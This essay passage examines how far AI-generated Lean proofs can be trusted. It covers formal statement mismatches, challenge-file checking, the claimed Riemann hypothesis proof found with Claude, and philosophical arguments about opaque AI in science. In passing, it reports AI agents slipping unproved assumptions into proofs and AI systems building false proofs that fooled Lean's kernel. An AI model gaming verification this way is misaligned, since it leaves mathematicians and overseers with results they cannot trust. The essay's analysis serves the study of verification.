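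This slip is fairly harmless. Nobody can prove a false statement unless the checker has a bug, so anyone who tried to prove this one would soon notice the zeros. Mistakes that make a statement *easier* to prove are more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Six kernels accepted the proof of a formal statement that its author had deliberately written to look like this conjecture. The kernels worked correctly, since a kernel only checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement it comes with.

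Suppose a file defines "prime" to include every odd number. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then has a one-line proof, because every such number is 1 plus an odd number. Someone who reads the theorem without the definition will be fooled, and checking the proof with another kernel would not help. The result lacks a *statement match*, meaning agreement between the theorem a program checked and the theorem people take it to be.

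### How much there is to read

Buzzard says that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell whether a formal statement is the right one. Judging this is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions the statement needs. The Hodge conjecture, a problem about the geometry of shapes defined by polynomial equations, is an extreme case. A formal statement of it submitted to Google DeepMind's collection of conjectures depends on more than 10,000 lines of new code, none of which is part of a proof.

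Axiom's theorem about the finite simple groups is also hard to read. The file containing its statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions, including the unchecked sporadic-group definitions that worried Buzzard. Sometimes a reader will not find a theorem's statement, as with about 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026.

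Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that Axiom proved it. The proof is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If the file had defined the Monster incorrectly, as some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the statement would be false, and no proof of it could have passed. But the proof is no evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that let too many groups onto the list or a definition of "simple" that left some groups out. The statement of the Hodge conjecture lacks even this partial support, because it comes without a proof.

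### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Comparator, the tool that Lean's manual recommends for possibly malicious proofs, lets someone other than the prover decide what the theorem is.

1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file. It contains the definitions and the theorem, with a placeholder where the proof should be.
2. The prover submits a file that contains a proof.
3. Comparator confirms that the submission proves the same theorem. The match has to include the definitions, since the same words could otherwise mean something else.

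A submission that redefines "prime" or adds an extra assumption will fail. But Comparator takes the challenge file as given. If that file defines "prime" to include every odd number, an honest submission will match it and pass. So someone still has to read the challenge file, and it matters who wrote it.

The file containing the formal statement is usually much shorter than the proof. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with Lean proofs and separate challenge files. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) found that the proofs took up about 21.6 million bytes and the statements only about 57,000, a ratio of 379 to 1. A specialist in the relevant field would need an afternoon or so to read each statement.

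Judging the statements would take longer, because the challenge files contain 218 definitions of their own, and a reader has to compare each with its usual meaning. The project's records use the term "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI did the checking, although Kallel and El Louadi allow that people may have read the statements without recording it. They fault OpenAI for not using Mathlib's definitions. That criticism is fair where Mathlib has the definitions, but it often lacks them, as with the Hodge conjecture.

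Some differences between a formal statement and the intended one don't matter, and it can take a specialist to tell which. In Flyspeck's version of the Kepler conjecture, the constant c in the error term cr² may differ for each packing. Kallel and El Louadi cite Scharf's 2017 observation that the intended statement needs a single c for all packings. The weaker version is enough for the conjecture as most people understand it, because the error term becomes negligible as r grows, whatever c is. But someone who wants to know how many balls fit into a container of a given size needs the stronger version, since a c that depends on the packing gives no definite limit.

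### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of OpenAI's ten results disproved a conjecture that Alain Connes made in the early 1980s. A group's *von Neumann algebra* is an algebra of operators built from the group. Connes conjectured that an infinite group can be recovered from this algebra if the group has Kazhdan's property (T), a kind of rigidity, and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements of the form hgh⁻¹. As Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, OpenAI constructed an infinite family of such groups that all have the same algebra, although no two of the groups are the same.

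A critic soon objected that OpenAI's groups do not satisfy the condition on conjugates. Kallel and El Louadi discuss the objection without taking a side, and treat it as a way a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. But they also report that the formal statement explicitly includes this condition and defines it in the standard way. If the groups did not satisfy it, the proof would have failed the check, whichever lemmas it used, unless the checker had a soundness bug or some other definition was wrong.

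The conjecture is false even if OpenAI got a definition wrong. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) gives a separate counterexample, a pair of groups found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou had a draft by 27 July, a few days before OpenAI's announcement.

Both constructions build a larger group from a commutative group D and a second group H that acts on D. The larger group's algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space derived from D, but not on how those points add together, so different groups can produce the same algebra. OpenAI kept H and changed D. In one version of D, adding any element to itself gives zero, while in another, some elements give zero only when four copies are added together. Zhou kept both D and H and changed how H acts.

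Zhou wrote the proof in ordinary mathematical language, so it does not rely on the 22 definitions in OpenAI's challenge file. This makes it useful evidence for the disproof, although the two constructions share an idea and AI helped with both. Zhou's proof does not confirm OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. That claim also answers Sorin Popa's later question of whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share an algebra, but for now the answer depends on OpenAI's own work.

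Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, went through 18 assessments of the ten results. Only one was about the Connes chapter, and it found no substantive error. Critics also need to make sure they are reading the intended statement. An early audit of another chapter had reported what looked like a real mistake in an argument about quantum games, but software had dropped a bar over a symbol when extracting the text from the PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The criticism was right about the altered formula, but that formula was not in the paper, and the auditors withdrew the claim.

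### The right theorem with a different proof

A formal proof can establish the intended theorem without confirming the written argument. DeDeo and Duede say that a formal proof corresponds to a written one only if the formal theorem adequately *represents* the written theorem and the formal proof *tracks* the steps of the written proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show how easily an AI can state a theorem correctly but replace its proof. They asked ChatGPT to write in Lean a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

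This is not surprising when the only test of success is whether Lean accepts the result. An AI typically drafts a translation, runs Lean, and revises until the proof passes. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it. When a person works through a proof and formalises each step in turn, we have some reason to think that the two versions correspond. We don't have that reason when the work is done by a program that will accept any route to the theorem.

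OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof also exists in two versions, one in its papers and one in the accompanying collection of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*. The Lean files contain two main theorems about flows under an outside force. The first is that, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. The second is a similar result for flows that repeat in space. OpenAI describes the files as formalisations of the "results" in its papers, so they may not follow the papers' proofs.

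Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the Lean statement does not match the paper's. One concerns an equation on a two-dimensional surface whose solution can be less smooth than its source, the function it starts from. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of the source, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The Lean theorem is therefore weaker than the result stated in the paper.

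The paper's own argument for this estimate is short:

1. Write the source as a sum of waves, one for each point k of a square grid. If the source has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave at k has size at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m + 4), where |k| is the distance of k from the origin.
2. By an earlier result in the paper, solving the equation multiplies that wave by at most a constant times 1 + |k|.
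3. Taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^m.
4. The result is at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−3. The number of grid points at a distance of about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite.

The Lean proof uses the exponent −4 where the paper has −3, and it needs an extra derivative to get −4. The paper's estimate looks fine given the earlier result, and the mismatch is little reason to doubt it, but the Lean theorem does not confirm it.

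The other difference is in a bound on the pressure, which is needed to prove that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound involves only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also involves how quickly that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses different inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare.

Neither mismatch affects the formal theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues accept as correct. They say they are not claiming the written proof is wrong, and they sensibly recommend giving it the same scrutiny as any other proof. Anyone who borrows the m + 4 estimate for another problem should check the version in the paper.

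People can find such differences partly because formal proofs contain many more intermediate statements than written ones. DeDeo and Duede give the example of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets of numbers whose sums overlap heavily. The written proof has 17 labelled statements, or about a hundred counting its numbered formulas and definitions. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations. A reader who cannot follow how Lean got from one declaration to the next can still compare many of them with the paper.

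It is not always worth making a formalisation match the paper exactly. Mathlib's definitions may suit a different argument better than they suit the author's, and a formaliser who uses them may produce a good proof that follows the paper only loosely. But it is a problem if people present such a proof as a check of the paper.

### Fetzer's argument

Kallel and El Louadi argue that a program could not, even in principle, also check whether the formal statement matches the intended one. They trace their argument to James Fetzer's 1988 paper *Program Verification: The Very Idea*, which appeared nine years after De Millo and colleagues attacked program verification in the same journal. Fetzer pointed out that a proof can only establish relations between formal objects. A physical computer is not a formal object, so no proof can guarantee that it will behave as formally described.

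Kallel and El Louadi replace the computer with a question that mathematicians have in mind:

1. Let Q be the question in ordinary mathematical language and S the formal statement that is meant to express it.
2. A mechanical check of whether S means Q can only compare formal things. Someone must therefore write Q formally, as S′.
3. A program may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this leaves open whether S′ means Q.
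4. Another formal version, S″, would raise the same question. The chain ends only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people wanted to ask.

The argument is convincing, but it does not show that the final judgement is difficult or unreliable. Hardly anyone who knows what a prime number is will misjudge a correct two-line definition of one. The argument also does not show that an AI cannot make the judgement. An AI can read a formal statement and give an opinion on what it means, as a person can. That opinion would be testimony, not proof, so its value would depend on how reliable the AI is. People would still have to settle the question, since it is about what *they* meant.

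The record of AI reviewers so far is not encouraging. In the spring of 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, using mainly other AIs to check that the translations were faithful. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who looked through them and could not find one without a fatal error. The reviewing AIs had missed these translation errors. This is weak evidence about what better models could do, but it shows that an AI reviewer's approval is not enough to establish that a translation is faithful.

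Bastounis and colleagues argue that perfect translation is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest number for which a certain equation has no whole-number solutions, sets r = 1/(n + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has solutions for every number, then n and r do not exist and the remark is meaningless. But one Lean function that finds the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation using this function would set r to 1, and Lean would accept the remark as a theorem. No program can decide, for every such equation, whether n exists.

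The default value of 0 is a trap, and readers of formal statements should look out for others like it. The general result is less worrying, because it rules out a translator that handles every conceivable text perfectly, which mathematicians have never had. People cannot settle every such case either, and a careful translator who doesn't know whether n exists can add its existence as an explicit assumption.

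### Making the last judgement easier

Readers who trust a shared library have fewer definitions to check. Thousands of people have relied on Mathlib's definition of a prime number, and a serious mistake in it would have caused trouble long ago. A definition that an AI wrote for a single theorem has no such history, so the number of definitions in OpenAI's files, 218, matters more than the files' size. However, a mistake in a shared definition would change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and readers would misunderstand those theorems even though they still followed from the axioms.

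People can also test a new definition by proving statements that should follow from it. For example, someone might prove that 2 and 7 are prime and that 1 and 9 are not. The test on 2 would have exposed the Isabelle definition of "prime" that no number met, and the tests on 1 and 9 would have exposed the false definition that admits every odd number. DeDeo and Duede call this stress-testing, and report a warning from Sidharth Hariharan, who works on formalising sphere packing, that some mistakes stay hidden "till you try something very bizarre or very deep".

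Fetzer's argument still applies to tests, because each test is itself a formal statement that someone has to understand. But tests replace one hard judgement with many easy ones. Few people can tell at a glance whether hundreds of lines define the Monster correctly, but many more could read a theorem saying that the group those lines define is simple and has the right number of elements. Nobody would need to read the theorem's proof. Two people could also write the definition separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent, which would catch any mistake that only one of them had made.

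For new and difficult subjects, someone still has to know what the definitions are supposed to mean. Few people both understand von Neumann algebras and read Lean fluently, and Kallel and El Louadi worry that AI can produce theorems much faster than such experts can check the statements. They assume the number of these experts will hardly grow over the next few years. Good libraries and tests would let each expert check more statements, so the shortage may be less severe than Kallel and El Louadi expect, but it seems real for now. They suggest that journals should require someone to certify that the formal statement expresses the intended question, and publish that person's name. Readers would then know whether a specialist or only another AI had compared the statement with the question.

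## The Riemann hypothesis, accepted before anyone understood the proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and 175,187 files of Lean code, but no paper. The code is about 17 million lines long. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it too unreadable to post. He admitted that he had not yet mastered large parts of the mathematics. The next day the Lean community declared "full confidence" in the proof.

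### What the hypothesis says

For any number s above 1, the zeta function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to every complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at every negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on). In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2.

The zeros control how far the primes stray from their expected frequency. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula overestimates the count by about 130. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes up to x never exceeds roughly √x times the natural logarithm of x. Thousands of published results assume the hypothesis. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7,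 11, 15, ...

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had proposed on Xena four questions to ask before believing that an AI-generated Lean proof establishes a theorem. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises them roughly like this:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
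4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?

The formal statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had one. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described it more than a year earlier. For every complex number s, it says:

If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Only the remark about 1 looks unfamiliar. The zeta function has no value there, but Lean makes every function return something everywhere, so the definition excludes 1. Loeffler and Stoll's project also proved Dirichlet's classical theorem on primes in such sequences, which would have been hard with faulty definitions. And since people wrote the statement before there was a proof, nobody could have tailored it to make the proof easier. OpenAI's ten results of August lacked this protection because their statements came with their own definitions.

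Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a timed record of the other checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the last file compiled at 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. The 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had doctored the library. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, records that dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof by the next day.

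To check whether the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a short challenge file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Alpöge's theorem matched the statement exactly in both Comparator and a separate comparison tool built into con-leche. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out unproved assumptions like those Axiom's agents had slipped into their work.

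The question about bugs was more pressing than it would have been a year earlier, since AI systems had built false proofs that fooled Lean's kernel that summer. Sutherland's record for 20 November lists these verdicts:

| Checker | What it accepted | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's own kernel | All 175,187 files, one by one | about 18:17 |
| nanoda | The whole exported proof | 19:05 |
| con-leche | The whole exported proof | 21:19 |
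| lean4lean | All 175,187 files, one by one | about 21:55 |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean gave no verdict because they could not handle one definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche could handle it, and the communities' statement lists con-ron among the checkers that accepted the proof. The statement also lists Lean's own kernel as having checked the export in one piece, though Maier still counted that run as unfinished on the morning of 22 November. This discrepancy hardly matters because the same kernel had already accepted every file separately.

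All this supports a slightly narrower claim than some headlines made. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis itself. For the generalised version, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) sets out all five of Alpöge's main theorems and explains why their statements are the intended ones. Mathematicians often use the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a broader family of functions, which the theorems do not cover.

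### Who could repeat the checks

Buzzard had to borrow a machine from Anthropic to check the company's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but nobody needed to do that this time. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, each ran the checks independently of Anthropic, Rubinstein on his university's servers.

Compiling the code is slow. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news article, that it takes 21 hours on a large rented machine, and Sutherland's build took less than a day. Rechecking the raw proof is much quicker. Anyone can download it from Sutherland's page as a 7.7-gigabyte file, which unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. Con-leche needs around 50 gigabytes of memory and checks the proof in under four minutes on 64 processor threads. Comparator needs about 100 gigabytes and takes far longer. Most laptops don't have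 enough memory to run either program, but a university department could easily run both.

People who use this file do not have to trust Sutherland. If he had altered it, the checkers would reject it unless it was still a valid proof of the same theorem, and then the change would not matter. Users do need the right challenge file, but they can produce one themselves from Mathlib.

Volunteers also tried to shrink the proof. They found that the final argument is only 6.6% of it and the rest builds tools for that argument, many of them absent from Mathlib. Deleting unused code shortened the proof by at most 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a complete rewrite in *grh-lean* under the user name lsernau. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, and an edition meant for reading has about 300,000.

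Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Its five theorems match the original's word for word, and six kernels accepted it in a run of about five hours. His servers could not run Comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. Jay reports that a machine with 12 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory can build the compact edition in an hour or two.

The rewrite follows the original closely, so it is not a second, independent proof. It is useful because many more people can check it and it leaves far less room to hide anything. Thomas's worry about a small exploit in a huge file hardly applies to 76,000 lines, which a team of experts could read.

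### A proof that people could read

Also on 20 November, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, released a draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) described the proof as "all human, with no AI". The draft was 940 pages long and had taken Masullo about twelve years. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who had supervised Masullo's doctorate, had been reading it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to spend another year polishing it, but Alpöge's announcement changed Vakil's mind.

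Some mathematicians were relieved to have an alternative. theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote "I know what I'll be reading" after contrasting a serious attempt that had been holding up under review with "something inscrutable" produced by company technology.

About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several people using different AI models had found problems in the draft. According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, one key calculation may be wrong and an inference elsewhere fails. The part meant to reach the final conclusion contains only placeholder text. Masullo said the draft was not fit to circulate and that he had known it contained many errors. Conrad said it was undergoing major revision.

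It would be unfair to treat this as the failure of a finished proof. The AI reports also need checking. Persiflage (2026) gives them little weight in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on a number theory blog, because ChatGPT often makes serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. But anyone could see without an AI that the draft's ending was missing, and that alone made it unreasonable to accept the theorem based on this draft.

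For a few hours, though, people had good reason to be optimistic. Vakil is an expert, and he had "great faith" in Conrad, who had read the draft. This was a chain of testimony like those Hardwig described, but it passed on an encouraging progress report that readers could easily mistake for a verdict. Alpöge's readers did not need such a chain, because a Lean file with a placeholder where the main theorem should be would have failed the axiom check at once.

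### The author's employer

Maier points out that Alpöge's announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut. Alpöge had the result by 16 November, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and waited several days to release it. He called the timing "horrible" and denied any cynical motive.

The checks make the interests of Alpöge's employer a much weaker reason for caution than they would be if his word were the only evidence. Suppose that before the announcement a reader gave Anthropic a 1 in 100 chance of finding a real proof and a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to build a fake that would fool every checker, and assumed the worst, that the company would publish either one. Once a file has passed every check, the odds are 100 to 1 that the proof is real. Both guesses are probably too pessimistic, and Sutherland told a reporter that the chance of anything being "fishy"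 was "approximately zero".

The checks were less independent of Anthropic than they look. Claude found the proof and had also written con-leche, under Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If that tool had misreported the checkers' output, two of the most careful records would both have been wrong. This is unlikely, because both men published their logs and dozens of other people compiled the code, and a sceptic can easily rule it out by typing in Sutherland's commands by hand.

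Alpöge's employer matters more for claims that nobody can check by repeating the work. He gives a timeline of about six weeks and describes repeatedly steering Claude towards the result until he could no longer keep up with it. OpenAI, by contrast, got almost all of its 377 October results from a simple prompt. Alpöge used an internal model, so outsiders cannot repeat the process to see how much of the work was his or how many attempts failed first. This doesn't matter to people who cite the theorem, but anyone who uses the episode as evidence of what Claude can do is relying on testimony from the company that sells it.

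### How far people have digested the proof

Alpöge's note did give experts an outline. He describes the argument as a descendant of Stepanov's method, which proves a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, one builds a polynomial that has a zero repeated m times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so the equation has at most D/m solutions, and a larger m gives a better bound.

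Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating one with a long chain of *theta lifts*, operations that carry functions attached to one group to another. An expert can learn something from this idea, but Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, could yet explain the proof from end to end.

Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three results released that day by how "digested" they were. The most digested is a proof that a frictionless fluid can develop a singularity without any outside force, which exists in a version people can read. The same result for fluids with friction is second. Its paper is technically readable and follows a strategy that experts had expected, but it still needs proper writing up. The Riemann proof is last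 because it existed only in Lean.

All three results have formal proofs, and the least understood proof was probably the most thoroughly checked. Tao's ranking is therefore very weak evidence of how likely each result is to be true.

AI proofs can move up from the bottom of such a ranking. OpenAI's October results included two proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the line with real part 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts had already worked through a proof of it.

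Similar work on the full hypothesis began at once. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page guide, written with help from three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and works through the simplest case in full. It then reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims in classical language, none of which it proves outright. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whose post Torres summarises, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

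### Should acceptance wait for understanding?

Conrad told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. Traditionally, readers trusted that a proof was right mainly because its author understood it, and the author could also answer their questions. The kernels now give better assurance than an author could, but readers cannot ask them questions. Alpöge can answer some, and Tao thinks it helps that there is at least a human author to ask.

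Persiflage rejects Conrad's objection and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. In Persiflage's view, Conrad's attitude belongs to a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it. Persiflage borrows Daniel Litt's comparison with the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. In this comparison, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everyone can try to read it. Persiflage later agreed with a critic that the comparison makes Alpöge sound too passive.

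A commenter on the same post argues that Conrad would also have to reject the classification of finite simple groups, since nobody understands all of that proof either. The comparison is not quite fair, because each article in the classification had an author who understood it, whereas much of the Riemann proof may never have been understood by anyone. The computer calculation in the four-colour proof is a closer precedent, and mathematicians came to accept that too.

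Thurston thought the four-colour proof was controversial because people wanted understanding more than reassurance. This was hard to test in the 1970s, because people also had good reasons to doubt the proof. Doubts about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had mostly gone within a day, but the dissatisfaction remained. Although Aaronson expected the proof to stand, he wrote that mathematicians "of course won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean". Thurston seems to have been right that people were missing understanding.

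This doesn't mean they should withhold acceptance. Within two days, volunteers had used the proof to establish Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). The inequality was already known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Without needing to know anything about theta lifts, the volunteers joined Alpöge's proof to an existing formalisation of this equivalence, and the combined result passed Comparator's check. This counts against Weatherall and Wolfson's view that a proof nobody can understand contributes nothing to what mathematicians are doing.

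Weatherall and Wolfson could reply that the volunteers had used the *theorem*, and that any reliable guarantee of its truth would have served them equally well. That is a good reply, but it narrows their claim to one about the value of proofs. They have a strong case for that claim, since a guarantee would do little to help someone extend the method to other L-functions. But a mathematician whose paper assumes the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption without waiting for Rubinstein to finish his guide.

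The better argument for insisting on understanding is about incentives. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for human understanding, the real goal, and that they are a worse proxy now that machines can produce them without it. If the community treats a problem as finished once the kernels accept a proof, nobody may get much credit for explaining it. Understanding may then come long after the proof, or never. Fifty years after Appel and Haken, the four-colour theorem still has no proof that a person can check by hand. Sanderson proposes giving "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. This seems wiser than refusing to cite a theorem that is known to be true, which would penalise the people who need it and do little for those trying to explain it.

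De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, ask whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many say chess and Go have been. If solving a problem only means learning whether a statement is true, the Riemann hypothesis is solved. People could accept it so quickly because the statement fits on one line and number theorists already knew what it meant. Theorems that depend on hundreds of new definitions cannot be accepted so quickly.

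## AI findings that no proof checker covers

Mathematicians could accept the Riemann hypothesis within a day because kernels had checked the proof. Many AI findings, such as a forecast that a hurricane will turn north or a judgement that a shadow on a mammogram is a tumour, are not theorems, so a kernel cannot check them. Even in mathematics, hundreds of the papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came without formal proofs. Anyone who relies on such findings needs some other reason to think they are right.

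### A source without character

Part of Hardwig's argument carries over to AI easily. If a machine's judgement on some question is better than mine, I will do worse by ignoring it, whatever sort of thing the machine is. But Hardwig also thought that relying on experts means relying on their character. *Contextual Trust* (2023) divides this character into truthfulness (a moral trait) and epistemic traits such as competence and realism about one's limits.

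Some of these qualities have counterparts that people can measure in a machine. Competence can be measured by the share of answers that turn out right. A system has a realistic view of its limits if about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely are true. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, attaches a confidence score to each part of a predicted structure, and biologists can compare the scores with laboratory measurements.

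Truthfulness is harder to replace. We can count how often a system makes false statements, but only under the conditions we test. Hardwig's layman wants an expert who would be honest even if nobody could check, and a test cannot easily establish that about a machine or a person.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that it is rational to defer to a system that has demonstrated its reliability, suits the subject and is open about its limitations. Deferring becomes irrational if the system cannot take account of an objection that a competent person would recognise. None of these conditions concerns character. The conditions are sensible, but most users cannot tell for themselves whether a system meets them. If they learn it from the company that sells the system, they are again relying on testimony.

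### Reliability without understanding

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition of epistemic opacity in 2009. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know every part of it that affects whether its result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know them all. A large neural network is essentially opaque even to its developers, unlike Appel and Haken's program, which was opaque only to people who had not studied it.

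Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can still be justified in believing what such a process produces. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, was developed for computer simulations. It holds that a researcher may believe a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four sources of evidence for that:

- *Verification and validation.* Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and validation tests whether its answers match the world.
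- *Robustness analysis.* Researchers change the assumptions and see whether the result survives.
- *History.* Earlier uses of similar methods succeeded or failed.
- *Expert knowledge.* Specialists judge whether the method and its output make sense.

Verification can check whether an airflow simulation correctly solves its equations, but a network trained on examples usually has no such equations, so verification is of little use. Trust in the network's results depends mostly on validation and its track record. Both are evidence of reliability only for cases like those already tried, and if nobody understands how the network works, it is impossible to tell in advance which new cases are similar enough.

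### Koskinen's argument

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that scientists need more from one another than reliability.

1. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. To manage this dependence they have to trust their colleagues, and mere reliance is not enough. A colleague can betray them, whereas a rope can only break.
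3. Only an agent who can take responsibility for its actions is a proper object of trust.
4. Scientists may depend on an instrument they don't understand if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust.
5. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system, so nobody can take full responsibility for it.
6. Scientists who use such systems therefore depend on something they cannot trust, and there is no person behind it whom they could trust instead.

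Koskinen concludes only that philosophers lack a satisfactory account of science done with AI, not that such science is worthless. Machery would reject the second step of the argument, since he thinks science could work with reliance alone.

In *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, Peters (2024) argues against the fifth. Taking responsibility for a system could mean understanding everything inside it that affects its output, or designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it works reliably. Peters thinks the first meaning is too demanding. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't understand the child's brain. Researchers cannot trace all the causes of their own conclusions either, so under the first meaning no scientist could take responsibility for a paper.

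The point about researchers seems right, but the one about parents does not help much. Making parents pay for a broken window compensates the neighbour, but it gives no one a reason to believe what the child says. Scientists need a reason to believe a result before they use it. On the second meaning of responsibility, a developer could give them that reason, provided its controls work. Peters concedes that the controls and auditing bodies for AI may not yet match those for human researchers, and warns that focusing on opacity could let companies avoid responsibility for products they chose to build.

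*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Biologists use its predictions although nobody can spell out everything the network picked up in training. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) makes the cost of accepting them explicit by listing three claims that cannot all be true:

- AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge.
- Predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless someone could derive them from established principles.
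- Scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque.

It keeps the first two and gives up the third, so a community could know something for reasons that none of its members can inspect.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) says that reliability may be enough for knowledge but is not enough for understanding, which is a separate aim of science. People can question human experts, dispute their claims and hold them to account. If no human understands an AI's output, the community has no such expert. Mathematicians also missed having one after the Riemann proof.

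When the question is just whether to believe a result, Koskinen's problem is serious only if nobody can test that result independently. If someone can, an ordinary colleague can take responsibility for the test, and other scientists don't need anyone to take responsibility for the machine's inner workings.

### Testing the result instead

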